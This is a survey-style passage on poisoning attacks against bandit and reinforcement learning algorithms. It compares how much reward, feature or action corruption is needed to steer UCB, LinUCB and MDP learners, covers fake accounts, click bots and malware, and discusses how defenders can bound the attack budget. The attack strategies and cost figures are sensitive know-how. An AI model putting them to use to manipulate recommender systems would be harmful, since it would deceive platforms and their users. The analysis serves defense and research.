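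If the attacker knows T, the total corruption needed to attack UCB falls to order √log T. This result assumes the attacker can change any single reward by any amount, which is impossible when rewards are clicks or star ratings. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives the first lower bound on the total corruption needed to attack UCB, and an attack that matches it up to factors of log log T. It suggests that UCB may be the easiest algorithm to exploit, and that randomized algorithms such as ε-greedy are harder to exploit.

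Liu and Shroff also present an attack that changes rewards as they arrive. They prove that the total change is of order log T against any algorithm with regret of order log T, even if the attacker does not know which algorithm it is. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, question whether this holds for every such algorithm. The attacker keeps updating the estimates that determine its changes, so the altered rewards do not come from fixed distributions, and a regret guarantee that assumes fixed distributions may not apply.

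Garcelon and colleagues study attacks on both rewards and user features. Their abstract gives a cost of order log T, but the detailed bounds for LinUCB grow like log² T for reward changes and log³ T for feature changes. They measure a feature change by the ℓ2 distance between the true features x and the altered ones x̃. This converts to a reward deviation, because

|θ·x − θ·x̃| ≤ ‖θ‖·‖x − x̃‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. The sum of the distances times ‖θ‖ is therefore an upper limit on C. Choosing an action for the wrong features adds at most twice this amount to the regret.

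In an MDP, an attacker may need more than one kind of access. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker that sits between the learner and the environment and can change rewards and replace actions. It intervenes only when the learner departs from the attacker's chosen policy. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, changing only the rewards fails in some problems, and replacing only the actions fails in others. Doing both works against any learner with regret of order √T. If reward changes can be any size, they are enough on their own. Each replaced action changes the transition law at that step by at most 2 in ℓ1 distance.

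An attacker needs more corruption to alter a fixed log, because the learner has already recorded the bad actions and cannot stop playing them. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers logs of several agents acting together. The attacker needs no corruption if the log already supports the attacker's policy. In the worst case, the corruption needed is within a factor of about A, the number of actions per agent, of the amount needed to reverse every recorded reward.

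| Study | What the attacker changes | How it counts cost | Growth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | Rewards of played arms | Sum of absolute changes | log T, or √log T against UCB if T is known |
| Liu and Shroff, online | Rewards of played arms | Sum of absolute changes | log T |
| Liu and Shroff, batch | Logged rewards | ℓ2 norm | Measured for single batches |
| Garcelon and colleagues, rewards | Rewards of played arms | Sum of absolute changes | log² T against LinUCB |
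| Garcelon and colleagues, features | Features of all users | Sum of ℓ2 distances | log³ T against LinUCB |
| Garcelon and colleagues, one user | Features of one user | Sum of ℓ2 distances | T, in simulations |
| Rangi and colleagues | Rewards and actions | Sum of reward changes, number of replaced actions | √T |
| *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Logged rewards | Total change | Number of records, in the worst case |
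| Zeng and colleagues | Adds fake records | Number of records, distance from true averages | log T against UCB |

### Attackers who pay per account

An additive budget C can be bounded by counting fake accounts. If N accounts submit q records each and rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is at most qN, and an elimination method that allows for an error of C/n after n records is protected. For fake accounts, this answers the common objection that real attackers pay for accounts, searches or break-ins, not for units of reward.

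The conversion is also fairly tight, because an attacker who pays per record has little reason to submit moderate ratings. In the main attacks Zeng and colleagues analyze, every fake record has the lowest possible value. If the items' true average is 0.6 and the lowest value is 0, C_F is 0.6 times the number of fake records.

However, neither number predicts the damage. Zeng and colleagues used MovieLens ratings to set the click rates of ten films, then attacked UCB to make it recommend the least popular one. Over a million rounds, UCB chose that film 99.68 percent of the time. When the attacker submitted the same number of fake records for each film, but at random times, UCB chose it 0.02 percent of the time. Both attacks used the same budget, so knowing the budget can help limit the damage but doesn't distinguish between them.

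The theorem behind the attack requires the lowest rating to be well below the target's average. With this experiment's settings, the gap would have to be more than 5, which is impossible because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The experiment therefore relies on a weaker condition that has to hold only when the attacker submits the fake records.

Zeng and colleagues assume a learner with no defense. A platform could learn only from responses to items it has shown, so that each fake account, like a click bot, would have to wait until its target was shown. But the platform would then discard genuine ratings of items it hasn't shown, which dilute the fake ones. If it keeps these ratings and their number grows in proportion to T, the attacker's cost may have to grow in proportion to T too.

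Expenses cannot be converted to C when one payment buys an unlimited number of changes. Garcelon and colleagues doubt that attackers can intercept all of a recommender system's traffic, since encryption and authentication usually protect it. They consider malware on one user's device more plausible. Such malware can change the browsing history the system receives, but it cannot easily fake a purchase.

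In their simulations, the cost of this attack grows in proportion to T, because the malware has to alter the features on every visit by the infected user. But the attacker may need only a single infection, so the summed cost is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. It is a better measure of how many visits the attack affects, which is about 1 percent if there are 100 equally active users.

### Defenders who do not know the budget

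Most guarantees that use C require a known budget. Corruption from sensors and outages does not react to the learner's draws, so C∞ is a suitable measure, and the model selection method of Wei and colleagues works without a known budget. Click bots, log editors and router intruders can react to what the learner did, so a defender against them needs an upper limit on C.

One answer is to treat the limit C as the minimum total corruption a successful attack needs. With 10 arms and a million rounds, a learner that allows for C = 1,000 has regret of order √(KT) + KC, or about 13,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. An attacker needs total corruption above 1,000 to break this guarantee, about 70 times the log T that is enough against UCB. Rangi and colleagues use the same reasoning for MDPs. Chen and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √T + C², so an attack whose total corruption grows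 more slowly than √T cannot make the algorithm's regret grow in proportion to T.

A larger budget does not help much if the attack grows with the traffic. Suppose 1 percent of a million page views are fake, all of them for one of ten ads, and that ad's true click rate is 0.05. If the bots never click, C is 500 and the corruption term KC is 5,000, or 0.005 per view. If they always click, C is 9,500 and KC is 95,000, or 0.095 per view. This is more than the ad's click rate, so the guarantee is of little use even if the platform knows the budget exactly.

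A platform can count only the fraud it detects. Garcelon and colleagues suggest comparing new average rewards with older ones, but they also describe an attack whose altered rewards look like ordinary data. According to Zeng and colleagues, the defense proposed in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* has regret that grows in proportion to T even without an attack.

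To base a budget for click fraud or fake ratings on evidence, a defender would need to know the share of fake records that pass its filters, the price of an account, and how many records an account submits before the platform blocks it. The bandit experiments of Jun et al., Liu and Shroff, Garcelon et al., and Zeng et al. do not provide these numbers because they use simulated rewards or public rating data rather than live systems. Calibration records could directly supply the limits for sensors, and downtime logs could do so for outages.
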